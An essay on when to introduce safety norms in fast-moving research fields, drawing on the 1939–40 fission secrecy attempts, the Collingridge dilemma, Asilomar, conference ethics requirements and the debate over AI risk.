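# When to introduce safety norms in fast-moving research communities

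## What counts as a research norm, an early proposal and a backlash

A research community is a group of people who work on related problems and judge one another's results. Sometimes a member asks the others to accept a new limit on what they do, publish or release. Some of these limits become ordinary practice. Researchers openly refuse others, or agree to them and then carry on as before. Timing may explain part of the difference. Researchers may resist a limit more before their field's habits have settled, or more afterwards, when they have habits to give up.

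In April 1939 a team of French physicists turned down a request from colleagues in New York to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions. By the summer of 1940 the editors of American journals were holding back papers on the same subject.

In 1939, the French physicists sent a telegram calling the proposal very reasonable but too late, because they had learned that the American press already had news of related work. Their view contradicts the idea that the request came too early in 1939 and at the right moment in 1940. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist behind the request, had anticipated this difficulty in 1935, when he warned that to many people it would appear "premature to take some action until it will be too late", as Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret*.

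Szilard's worry is close to what scholars of technology call the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology becomes harder to control as its effects become better known. People who want to act early stress that habits quickly become hard to change, while those who want to wait reply that nobody can write a sensible rule for a danger nobody yet understands. Others doubt that timing matters much compared with how burdensome a rule is, who proposes it and whether anyone enforces it.

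### Norms and rules

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. They write about states, but the definition also applies to researchers. A research norm is a shared expectation about how researchers conduct, publish or release their work, whether or not a written rule enforces it.

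That last clause is there because a community's rules can differ from its norms. The American Psychological Association had rules requiring psychologists to share their data, but *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* points out that psychologists have often not done so. Norms can also exist without formal rules. Many of the computer security researchers who took part in *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) learned their ethics from their advisors and now influence their own students in the same way.

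Norms are also distinct from behaviour. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, quoted in *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists*, called them standards "by which actual behavior is judged". A biologist who skips a safety precaution and then hides the omission gives good evidence that the norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink look for this kind of evidence. When the United States explained at length why it still needed land mines in South Korea, they took this as a sign that American officials recognised an emerging norm against mines.

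Agreement on a norm can also be partial. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms of science: open sharing of findings, judging claims by method and not by authority, disinterestedness, and organised scepticism. These are among the oldest and most familiar research norms, yet the survey in *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* found only a small majority of researchers clearly committed to three of them, and weaker support for disinterestedness.

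Research norms differ in what they restrict. A conduct norm limits what researchers may do at all. In 1974, the biologist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked their field to defer certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA combined from different sources. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, contrast this with Szilard's request, which left physicists free to run any experiment. Szilard proposed a publication norm, which limits what researchers may share. Publication norms can also require authors to add information. From 2020, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required each paper to include a statement about its ethical aspects and consequences for society, one of the examples that Sundaram (2023) gives in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*. A safety norm permits the work but prescribes precautions. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California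 recommended safety norms that matched the level of laboratory containment to the estimated risk of each experiment.

These kinds of norm burden researchers in different ways, so different people are likely to object to each. A scientist who withholds a paper loses credit. A ban on an experiment can end a whole line of research. A containment rule costs money, which is harder on poor laboratories than on rich ones.

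### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. During emergence, a few people, called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade everyone else. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later campaigned for armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutrals. If enough members adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins. The remaining members then adopt it quickly, often without pressure at home, because they want to belong, to look legitimate and to think well of themselves. The final stage is internalisation, when people follow the norm more or less automatically and stop discussing it.

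Norms can spread at an uneven pace. Twenty countries adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink say that many norms stall before the tipping point.

Some of this needs adjusting for laboratories. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that tipping seldom happens before about a third of states have adopted a norm, but that some states are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Secrecy is an extreme case. In early 1939 only two groups, one in Paris and one at Columbia University, were running the experiment that mattered most for chain reactions. Szilard's circle had won over leading physicists in Britain and America, far more than a third of the people concerned, but the plan still failed because the Paris group refused.

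Funders, journals, conferences and employers also act as gatekeepers in research communities, because they can make compliance a condition of money or publication. Nearly all important American physics papers went through John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. A norm entrepreneur with the support of such an editor can get compliance even from researchers whom nobody has persuaded.

Even a young field inherits expectations from the fields its members came from. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that new norms always have to compete with older ones. Research on nuclear fission was only weeks old when Szilard asked for secrecy, but the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi objected that publication was basic to scientific morality.

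### Three meanings of "early"

A proposal can be early in three senses. It can come only a few years after the field began. It can come before members of the community largely agree on their methods, their publication habits and what counts as misconduct. Or it can come before anyone can do the dangerous thing that worries the proposer. People who argue about timing often conflate these senses.

A proposal can be early by one measure and late by another. Suppose that in 2030 a group of biologists finds a way to design fungi that kill crop pests, and in 2032 one of them proposes that nobody should post complete design files for strains that might infect people. The proposal is early by the calendar, because the field is two years old. It is also early relative to the danger, because no laboratory can yet make a strain that survives at human body temperature. But it is late relative to the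 community's habits if the founders all came from genomics, everyone in genomics posts complete files, and the new field's journals already reject papers without them.

Now suppose instead that the biologists argue about methods for fifteen years and never form a habit about files, and that a strain that infects people appears in the tenth year. Someone who makes the same proposal in the fifteenth year is late by the calendar and relative to the danger, but early relative to the field's norms, because the biologists still have no settled habit.

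A proposal is early if it comes before the practice it would govern has become routine in the community, and late if it comes after. This definition uses how settled the practice is because that concerns what people would have to give up, and so bears most directly on backlash. The age of the field and the state of the danger are separate facts about a case.

In *Culture in Action*, the sociologist Ann Swidler draws a related distinction between settled periods, when culture supplies people with a stock of habits and skills, and unsettled periods, when explicit ideologies govern what they do. If research communities behave the same way, researchers in an unsettled field would likely argue openly about a proposed norm, while those in a settled field might resist it just by continuing to work as they already do.

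It is hard to measure how settled a research norm is. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, traced agreement through citations and found that as scientists come to accept a claim, the divisions between camps matter less to the overall citation network. Earlier researchers tried journal rejection rates, and *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* describes the dispute over whether those rates measure consensus at all. Both methods track agreement about findings rather than about norms. Scientists can all accept that smoking causes cancer without agreeing on how to share data.

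Checking what researchers put in their papers is a better way to identify norms. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examines ten papers on AI alignment, the study of how to keep AI systems' objectives compatible with human values. Nine discussed their limitations in some substance, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The study was a small pilot with a single coder, and Navaie calculates that the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Even at that share, independent checking would not be routine in the field.

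A norm can also be more settled in one field than in a neighbouring one. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) describes three ethical norms that cybersecurity researchers commonly expect one another to follow, to introduce them to researchers in natural language processing (NLP) security. The same rule might count as late in cybersecurity and early in NLP security.

### Recognising backlash

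Backlash here means resistance to a proposed norm. Researchers may object publicly, refuse to comply, or comply only superficially, for instance by pasting the same two sentences into every ethics statement. They may also get the norm weakened before it takes effect or repealed afterwards. Each form of resistance leaves different evidence, such as open letters, the share of papers that meet a requirement, or successive drafts of a rule.

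Political scientists often use "backlash" more narrowly. Mansbridge and Shames (2008), in *Toward a Theory of Backlash*, propose limiting it to acts of coercive power, excluding persuasion. Good Authority's *Good to know what is public backlash* limits it to reactions that are intense, enduring and widespread. Madsen, Cebulak and Wiebusch, in *Backlash Against International Courts*, distinguish backlash, which forces major reform of a court or even dismantles it, from pushback, which only tries to influence the court's future decisions.

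The definition of backlash affects how much of it a study finds. Madsen and colleagues used a strict definition when they compared five cases in *Resistance to International Courts* (2018), and they found pushback in all of them but hardly any backlash. Applied to research, a definition that strict would miss most of what people who propose norms complain about, such as grumbling, foot-dragging and empty paperwork. But the broad definition covers both an irritated letter and a repeal, so using it requires recording how severe the resistance was in each case.

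The kind of objection also matters. *International Norm Disputes* (2023), a comparison of six international norms including the ban on torture and the moratorium on commercial whaling, concludes that norms tend to weaken when challengers deny their core claims and to hold up when the dispute is about how to apply them. Those were existing norms, and a proposal is presumably more fragile. Still, Fermi objected to secrecy itself, while the French, judging by their telegram, accepted the principle and objected to the timing.

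Silence is harder to interpret than a backlash, because people don't react to a norm they have fully internalised or to one they all ignore. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris team, about possibly withholding results, and added that a cable might follow. Joliot and his colleagues did not answer, but they had not agreed to anything. When no cable came for weeks, they assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and they published their results.

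Something similar can happen on a larger scale. The computer security conference USENIX Security made ethics sections mandatory for 2025. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) reports that the conference rejected over 20 per cent of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because they lacked the section. Many authors had not expected the requirement, and a count of public protests would have missed them.

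Researchers' impressions of what their colleagues think are also unreliable. The *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences* asked scholars how many people in their discipline post data or code online, and their estimates were well below the share of respondents who reported having done so. Some of that gap may be because respondents overstated their own sharing, or because people who share were more likely to answer. Even so, someone who relies on such impressions when proposing a norm can easily misjudge how much support it has.

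### Five facts, and how far they go

Comparing cases requires the same facts about each: how settled the practice was, what researchers would have to give up to comply, who proposed the norm, how people reacted, and what became of it. The facts below about the two attempts at fission secrecy come mostly from Weart.

| | Spring 1939 | Summer 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Settledness | Fission research was weeks old, but open publication was a long-standing custom | European scientists at war had stopped publishing on fission; Americans mostly had not |
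| Cost of compliance | Loss of priority if others published first; for the French, perhaps loss of funding | Delay, with a promise to print the papers later under their original dates |
| Proposer | In French eyes, two refugees on the outskirts of Columbia's physicists | Gregory Breit, a member of the National Academy of Sciences with a committee behind him |
| Reaction | Leading British and American physicists agreed, Fermi reluctantly; the Paris team refused | Some raised eyebrows; editors and leading scientists agreed |
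| Outcome | Collapsed within weeks | Took full effect within weeks; still nominally in force in June 1945 |

Outsiders most easily overlook what researchers give up by following a norm. Szilard came to see this, and after the failure of 1939 he suggested to a government committee that physicists who had not yet made a name for themselves should receive extra salary for keeping quiet.

Almost every row of the table changed between the two attempts. The war had changed too, and by June 1940 German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, the leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. Breit also needed only American journals to cooperate, whereas Szilard had needed the agreement of researchers in Paris. We can't tell from these two attempts how much of the change was due to timing. Most norms offer even less evidence, because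 they get only one serious proposal, under conditions that don't recur.

Some cases are remembered much better than others. Sundaram observes that people have invoked the Asilomar meeting as a model for nanotechnology, geoengineering and AI. Proposals that were dropped after informal conversations are not invoked this way, and few of them leave papers behind. A list of famous cases will therefore contain too many successes, along with a few spectacular failures. Aidinoff and Kaiser recommend using several analogies at once and noting where each one stops fitting, which helps but does not recover the forgotten cases.

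Records conflict even in well-documented cases. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, lists Fermi among the physicists behind the early efforts to restrict publication and congratulates scientists on their "complete cooperation" in 1940. Weart, who had the letters and interviews, reports that Fermi answered Szilard's first approach with "Nuts!" and lost his temper over secrecy again in 1940. Szilard, too, seems to have remembered his own position as firmer than it was. In *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls telling Joliot firmly by letter that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. In the letter that Weart summarises, Szilard was more tentative, writing that perhaps steps should be taken, that nothing was decided, and that a cable might follow.

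## The case for introducing norms before practice settles

People who want norms early argue that a community is freest to choose how it works before anything depends on the choice. Winner (1980) wrote in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that "the greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" someone introduces a technique. He thought that equipment, investment and habit then fix the choice so firmly that the original flexibility practically vanishes.

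One of Langdon Winner's examples in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. The machine handled the plants so roughly that agricultural researchers bred tougher, less tasty tomatoes to survive it. It also cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms, and the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Anyone who proposed a gentler machine after that would have had to win over farmers whose fields and crops already suited the existing one.

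*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) assesses how well countries have prepared for the possibility of conscious AI. It similarly recommends building the necessary institutions now, while AI designs are still changing, because the designs may be too entrenched to govern by the time anyone proves that a system is conscious.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known version of the argument comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, he argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know what those effects are or will be and are able to change the technology. He thought these two conditions seldom hold at the same time.

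Collingridge used the car as an illustration. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Seventy years later the harm was obvious, but the car was very hard to change. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his summary of the second half of the problem: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

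Collingridge thought better forecasting would not have helped much. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains why by distinguishing risk from ignorance. A gambler who rolls a die takes a risk, because she knows the possible results and their odds. The engineers of 1908 were in ignorance, because they could not even list the possible outcomes and so could not assign probabilities to them.

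Technologies become harder to control mainly because they come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. Genus and Stirling add two more causes from Collingridge's work. Competitors put their effort into improving the design they all share and stop exploring alternatives, and experts who are close to a technology shield it from criticism. For example, in the 1930s one scientist so dominated research on lead in the environment that his findings set a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

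*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) points out that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. He was mostly thinking of technologies spreading through society, but a practice can become routine in laboratories years before any product reaches the public. When that happens, the dilemma is worse for research norms than for technologies such as cars, because habits form sooner but evidence of harm does not.

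### Decisions that people can correct

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not believe control was hopeless, although people often cite his dilemma as if it showed that. He expected mistakes, so he recommended what he called corrigible decisions, in which people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and correcting it costs little.

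In practice this means moving in small steps, watching for errors from the start, keeping several alternatives available, and preferring many small installations to a few large ones. Genus and Stirling found that writers on responsible innovation, a policy movement that asks researchers and funders to anticipate the effects of their work, often cite the dilemma but neglect much of this advice.

Collingridge's remedy, to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, also applies to norms. A biologist can publish a withheld design file next year but can never recall a published one. Withholding is easier to correct than publishing, at least if the delay does not do too much harm. The same reasoning favours a provisional norm, with a stated trial period or review date, over a permanent one. It gives weaker support to banning a whole line of research, because a team that breaks up may not re-form.

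Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that nobody can estimate how much while a technology is new. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it or known whether their mistakes would be serious enough to justify the expense. Croy still wants developers to include some correctable options among those they pursue. He also thinks total ignorance is less common than Collingridge supposed, because someone planning an electric car in 1990 could foresee far more of its consequences than Henry Ford's generation could for its own cars.

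Genus and Stirling object, on more political grounds, that Collingridge wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say but did not explain how to identify them or how they would gain influence over powerful organisations. They also see a conflict between his preference for small steps and problems such as climate change that seem to call for fast, large ones. Liebert and Schmidt worry that strict use of his criteria could stop people from developing new technologies at all.

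Croy's objection is probably the most serious one for someone proposing a research norm. A proposer who can name a specific harm and the step that would cause it can at least roughly weigh that harm against the norm's inconvenience. A general feeling that a field is dangerous is too vague for this comparison, and it leaves the proposer with little to say to colleagues who ask what the inconvenience is for.

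### How a research field becomes hard to change

The invented field from the previous section, in which biologists design fungi to kill crop pests, illustrates how entrenchment could work in research. Suppose the founders publish complete design files. Within a few years, programmers write software that reads these files, and other laboratories use the files to compare results. A norm against publishing complete files would then break the software and make new results hard to compare with old ones.

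Real fields show signs of the same process. *The software space of science* (2026) suggests that switching costs, training and community norms may keep researchers using their existing tools even when better ones appear. It also suggests that fields may have settled on tools that work well. Both could be true, and researchers have even more reason to keep a tool that works well.

Research methods settle too. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that scientists must agree on methods, data and standards of evaluation before they can make progress together, and that they then choose more conservative research. In one of its examples, early AI researchers favoured symbolic methods, which use explicit rules, partly because they lacked the data and computing power for neural networks. Neural networks later returned to favour, so a settled method can be displaced once circumstances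 change enough.

Students learn these habits from the people who supervise them. A doctoral student may run her own experiments, but Sundaram points out that the head of the laboratory usually sets the direction, with funding and career progress in mind. A student who agrees with a new norm may therefore be unable to follow it. Sundaram also sees an opportunity, because new people enter a field every year and teachers can influence them before they form habits.

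Researchers who can't easily move to another discipline have more reason to stay and fight a rule they dislike. Established scientists who change discipline tend to be penalised for it, and *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a similar penalty among applicants to doctoral programmes, who have hardly any reputation to lose. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of that penalty. The study concerns changes of discipline rather than changes of norm, so it bears on backlash only indirectly.

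Commercial money also gives people outside the laboratory a stake in the technology. The legal scholar Edward Parson observes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms are delayed and spread across everyone. By the time regulators act, the technology has supporters with a financial interest in keeping it. In the fungus field, these might be seed companies whose products depend on free access to the files.

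A laboratory that adopts a limit on its own may lose credit, staff or grants to rivals that don't, so all of them have to adopt it together. That should be easier when a field has only a few laboratories, but it isn't guaranteed. Szilard needed the agreement of only two groups in 1939 and still failed to get it.

### Knowledge and control

Collingridge's argument ties knowledge and control to the age of a technology, but Parson considers them separately. Knowledge conditions are good when people understand what the risks are, which activities affect them and how. Control conditions are good when people have the technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support to act.

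Separating the two helps explain some successes that Collingridge's argument would not lead us to expect. Knowledge can come early, as when a new industrial process gives off a pollutant that chemists have understood for decades. In civil aviation and nuclear power, by contrast, rare accidents have complicated causes that are hard to predict. But relatively few organisations run these systems, those organisations are technically competent, and almost everyone agrees on the need for strict safety. Engineers can add several layers of protection without knowing exactly which failure each will prevent.

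Parson finds an extreme version of this combination in research that might itself cause a catastrophe. He discusses recombinant DNA, experiments with influenza viruses, and two particle colliders, at Brookhaven and CERN. A few experts feared that colliding heavy nuclei might set off a process that would destroy the Earth, while others thought this impossible. Nobody could settle the matter from experience, because the experiments would disturb nature in ways people never had.

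Knowledge of the risk was extremely poor, but Parson judges this kind of risk unusually easy to control. Public funders choose which research to support and can attach conditions, as they do for experiments on human subjects, and their decisions also influence privately funded researchers. Governments or scientists can impose a moratorium while they assess the danger. The researchers form small, closely connected networks and understand the technical questions, so they can debate a risk without much inflammatory rhetoric. The two colliders did not need a moratorium, because no other facility could run the experiments and both were still under construction during the debate.

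Most of these advantages probably weaken as a field grows, because companies fund more of the work and researchers no longer all know one another. If so, Parson's analysis supports introducing norms while funders still have leverage and researchers can still talk to one another, which is a better argument for early norms than one based only on how much time has passed.

His analysis is less encouraging about loosely defined technologies, which he says include AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Each name covers many activities with different risks, but public debate tends to treat it as one thing. A rule aimed at the whole category can burden harmless work and miss dangerous work. Researchers can also work around a poorly defined rule, as they did when legislators tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on the global governance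 of AI, mentions that some early efforts to regulate activity in cyberspace similarly reached too far.

AI research has features of both groups. Some of its risks may arise in the laboratory, where funders and employers have influence, but the term "AI" doesn't specify what anyone should stop doing. A norm about one practice, such as releasing a particular kind of model, avoids some of the vagueness of a norm about AI research in general.

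### Weak points in the argument

Early control is easy only if somebody has the power to exercise it. Liebert and Schmidt point out that the dilemma depends on the assumption that someone outside a technology can steer it. A young field may have no journal of its own, no professional society and no agreement about who can speak for it. Parson gives the example of gene-editing kits that cost about $200. A hobbyist who uses one at home does not need a public grant and may never meet a biosafety officer.

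Early proposals can also meet resistance unrelated to entrenchment in the new field. Parson describes a regulatory culture in which people presume that research may go ahead unless someone shows a compelling reason against it. Early proposers seldom have one because the evidence comes late. When Parson wrote, calls for strict limits in AI and the life sciences had already drawn forceful objections on grounds of liberty. Fermi's anger at Szilard's request fits this pattern.

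Late control sometimes works. Parson says that people who want to limit a familiar kind of pollution often lose at first but have the advantage in the long run, because the harm becomes harder to deny as the activity grows, and engineers show that they can reduce it at moderate cost. That is roughly what happened with car exhaust. Winner describes how disabled people in the United States drew attention in the 1970s to buses, buildings and pavements that shut them out, after which designers began to rebuild these. Supporters of early norms can't reasonably say that late change is impossible, but they can reply that it would have been cheaper sooner, and that catching up is no use if the damage is irreversible.

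Some apparent successes of early caution may have been luck. Recombinant DNA research and the collider experiments went ahead after experts had assessed the risks, and no catastrophe followed. Parson allows that the assessments may have been sound, but also that each case may have meant "taking a perilous step and simply being lucky". This makes it very hard to know whether early norms make research safer. It matters less for studying backlash, because researchers' objections and compliance leave evidence whether or not the danger was real.

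Parson nevertheless favours earlier intervention, including some restrictions on research itself, provided that the authorities can tighten or loosen the rules as they learn more. He concedes that this would shift some power from democratic bodies to technical experts.

### What this view predicts about backlash

Winner, Collingridge and Parson wrote about control over technology, so a theory of backlash has to be inferred from their work. If people resist a norm because of what they stand to lose, the same norm should meet more resistance after a practice has become routine than before. The strongest opposition should come from those who have built the most on the practice, such as heads of large laboratories and companies with products to sell. Students and newcomers should object less, unless their supervisors' projects depend on the practice.

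The objections will probably change too. Before a practice settles, critics are likely to argue mostly that nobody has shown any danger. Afterwards, they are likely to admit the danger more often and object to the expense or complain that rivals won't comply. Early norms will probably work best in small, publicly funded fields. Researchers may ignore a norm that nobody has the authority to promote or enforce.

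An early norm can also look more popular than it is, because it is easy to agree not to do something that nobody can do yet. The fungus researchers might all promise to withhold files for strains that infect people, then change their minds when such a strain turns out to be useful for testing drugs. A fair test therefore has to measure resistance twice, once when someone proposes the norm and again when following it first means giving up something useful. If early norms prevent entrenchment, resistance should still be fairly low the second time, because few people will have built their work around the practice.

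The prediction would be wrong if early proposals regularly drew strong opposition from researchers with little to give up, or if established communities readily accepted limits that required them to give up a lot.

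## The case for waiting until practice and evidence settle

Collingridge's dilemma can also support waiting. If nobody can foresee a technology's effects while it is new, whoever writes rules for it at that stage is partly guessing, and colleagues have reason to object. People who favour waiting can accept that habits harden and still argue that an early rule is so likely to be wrong that a field does better to adopt a good one later, even if it is harder to introduce by then.

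The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early can entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm. Bad rules can become entrenched just as bad practices can. For example, an ethics form that catches no problems can be hard to remove once it has a template, a committee and staff to process it.

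### Guessing at the danger

A norm helps only if it restricts what turns out to be dangerous. Suppose researchers who design fungi to kill crop pests agree to withhold the files for any strain that can grow at human body temperature. Eight years later, farm workers fall ill from breathing the spores of ordinary strains, which can't grow in the body but cause severe allergies. The norm has delayed medical researchers who wanted the files without protecting the farm workers. Because of it, researchers in the field may also have believed they had already dealt with safety.

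Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for waiting in 2023. Gizmodo reported that he compared regulating AI to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. In PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*, he calls the debate on existential risk "very premature" until someone has a design for a system that can rival a cat at learning. The airline comparison is weaker than it sounds, because American law required licences for pilots and aircraft from 1926, long before the first jet airliner, and much of what those rules covered also applied to jets. The cat comparison at least gives a condition for ending the wait, although people could argue for years about whether a system had met it.

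Forecasters disagree widely about the risk LeCun had in mind. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that nine expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 per cent. A study of 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, put the chance of AI causing human extinction by the end of this century at 0.38 per cent. The questions and periods differ, but probably not by enough to explain an eightyfold gap. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, concludes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She suspects that the lower figure is nearer the truth, but someone who is clueless about a risk can't be confident that it is small.

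The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to reduce this uncertainty first. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Ting Zhu, who works on mirror-image versions of biological molecules, has raised a related objection to a broad moratorium in his field.

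The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against labeling some risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority. This objection is especially relevant to research, because the danger of an experiment that nobody has run is always speculative. If physicists had ignored such dangers, they would not have assessed the risks of the colliders at Brookhaven and CERN.

### Reviewers without a shared standard

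In a young field, the people who apply a norm may also disagree about what it means. In 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review some of its submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that one committee flagged 23 of these papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, with only three papers in common.

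*Making Intelligence* (2022) found a similar problem with benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. It concludes that the field collectively knew too little for reviewers to judge rigorously whether authors had adequately anticipated certain ethical risks. Inconsistent review probably produces some backlash of its own, because an author whose paper is flagged while a colleague's similar paper passes has a grievance even if she agrees with the norm.

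Waiting doesn't necessarily produce agreement. Researchers who measure the internet have had much longer to agree on ethics, but one interviewee in *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) said the field still has no minimum standard, and that conferences and their reviewers all apply different ones. Papers on censorship need to say far more about ethics than papers on traffic analysis, which often include four or five sentences. The lack of agreed rules was already a problem in 2015, when the programme committee of the networking conference SIGCOMM accepted a censorship paper but published a statement of ethical concern alongside it.

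The same researcher thought better standards would require better-informed reviewers, which would require doctoral programmes that teach ethics and universities that discuss it with one another. None of that happens just because a field gets older. Reviewers also need practice, and the NeurIPS committees could hardly have learned which papers to flag without being asked to flag any. The two committees also disagreed about scientific merit, with 203 papers recommended for acceptance by only one of them, yet few people would conclude that conferences should postpone peer review until reviewers agree.

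### False alarms

Someone who warns of a danger that fails to appear may lose credibility, and colleagues may then ignore the next warning even if it is correct. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus fears that premature claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, may leave a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when AGI does arrive. He argues that these claims also made governments covet the technology and drew attention away from present problems such as cybercrime.

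Marcus predicts a loss of credibility but does not measure one, and such a loss is hard to separate from ordinary disbelief. wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that in November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected an AI able to match an AI company's researchers in 2027. That forecast could still fail and embarrass its makers. But when wennerberg asked at a book talk why protesters against data centres and activists worried about extinction have so little contact, the audience was already laughing. wennerberg attributes some of the disbelief to the way researchers talk about the risk. One mentioned possible human extinction as though it were a fun fact, and another gave a roughly 20 per cent chance of disaster within a year, with dry qualifications.

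A forecaster who gives a 20 per cent chance of disaster is not wrong if no disaster comes, although many people will remember the forecast as wrong. A warning can also look false because people acted on it in time. People who propose norms can protect their credibility by claiming less. A biologist who says "we don't know whether this is safe, so let's hold off for a year and check" loses little credibility if the work proves safe. The worry about false alarms therefore counts against confident predictions more than against provisional norms.

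### Clark's two elephants

Anyone who writes a rule before a practice exists has to imagine the practice. Engineers who write technical standards know this difficulty well, and David Clark, an MIT computer scientist who helped design the internet, has a theory about when to write a standard. Andrew Tanenbaum explains the theory in his textbook *Computer Networks*, in a passage that a blog reposted as *A Critique of the OSI Model and Protocols* (2014).

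In Clark's theory, activity around a new subject peaks twice, and he calls the two peaks elephants. The first comes when researchers hold meetings and publish papers. Activity then falls until companies discover the subject and invest billions, which creates the second peak. Clark's theory is that engineers should write the standard in the dip between the two. If they write it sooner, they may produce a bad standard because they don't yet understand the subject. If they write it later, companies will ignore it because they have already invested in different approaches. If the dip is very short, engineers may not have time to write a good standard before companies invest.

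Tanenbaum applies the theory to OSI, a set of protocols (rules by which computers exchange data) that many experts in 1989 expected to dominate. When OSI appeared, universities were already using a rival set, TCP/IP. Equipment makers didn't want to support both, so each waited for another to adopt OSI first, and none did. Tanenbaum also blames OSI's technology, its implementations and the politics around it.

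OSI's designers drew up a general framework before they had a working network to base it on, whereas TCP/IP became a standard after people had built and used it. That supports the idea that rules fit better when they follow practice. But OSI also reached the market late, after its customers had grown used to other protocols, which is the problem advocates of early norms warn about.

Clark's theory favours waiting for research to calm down, but only until large investments begin. In a fast-moving field, the investments may come first. AI companies are investing huge sums while researchers are still changing the methods, so there may be no lull between the two in which to write norms.

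The theory also applies imperfectly to safety norms because people have different reasons to follow them than to follow technical standards. A manufacturer wants its equipment to work with everyone else's. As ACM Queue points out, the right standard at the right time also saves developers design work by giving them a stable foundation to build on. A laboratory that withholds a design file gets no comparable benefit. It makes a sacrifice for other people's safety, and it would do better if its rivals withheld their files while it published. Agreement on methods doesn't remove that temptation. Mistakes are also harder to undo, because nobody can recall a dangerous file after its release, whereas an engineer can often build a converter between two incompatible networks.

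Clark didn't want to wait on security. His slides for a July 1992 talk to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, don't include the graph with two humps. The elephants in *A Cloudy Crystal Ball* (1992) are mostly large problems approaching from a distance, and he wondered how much people should fear each one. On security he wrote "A time for ACTION!!!" and told his audience always to ask what would happen if they did nothing. Bradner (2006), in *Internet architecture*, thought the talk had aged well because almost the only elephant that had come to nothing was ATM, a networking technology that telephone companies promoted.

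### Losing first and winning later

Clark warned in 1992 that "Things get worse slowly. People adjust." He saw gradual harm as a reason people fail to act, but in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson describes it as eventually helping people who want controls.

Advocates of pollution controls often lose the first round or two of a dispute. Their opponents argue that the activity is too small to matter or too valuable to restrict, that regulators are singling it out unfairly, or that nobody has a workable alternative. As the activity grows, it becomes harder to call it small. The dispute also helps produce an alternative, because arguing over whether a remedy is feasible gives engineers a precise question to work on, and they often find a cheaper remedy.

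If research norms follow the same course, resistance to them should fall over time. Researchers would have more habits to give up, but they could see the harm and would find compliance less of a burden. They might dismiss a proposal in a field's third year and accept it almost unchanged in the fifteenth. It would count against this view if established communities kept resisting after the harm had become plain and the remedy easy to adopt.

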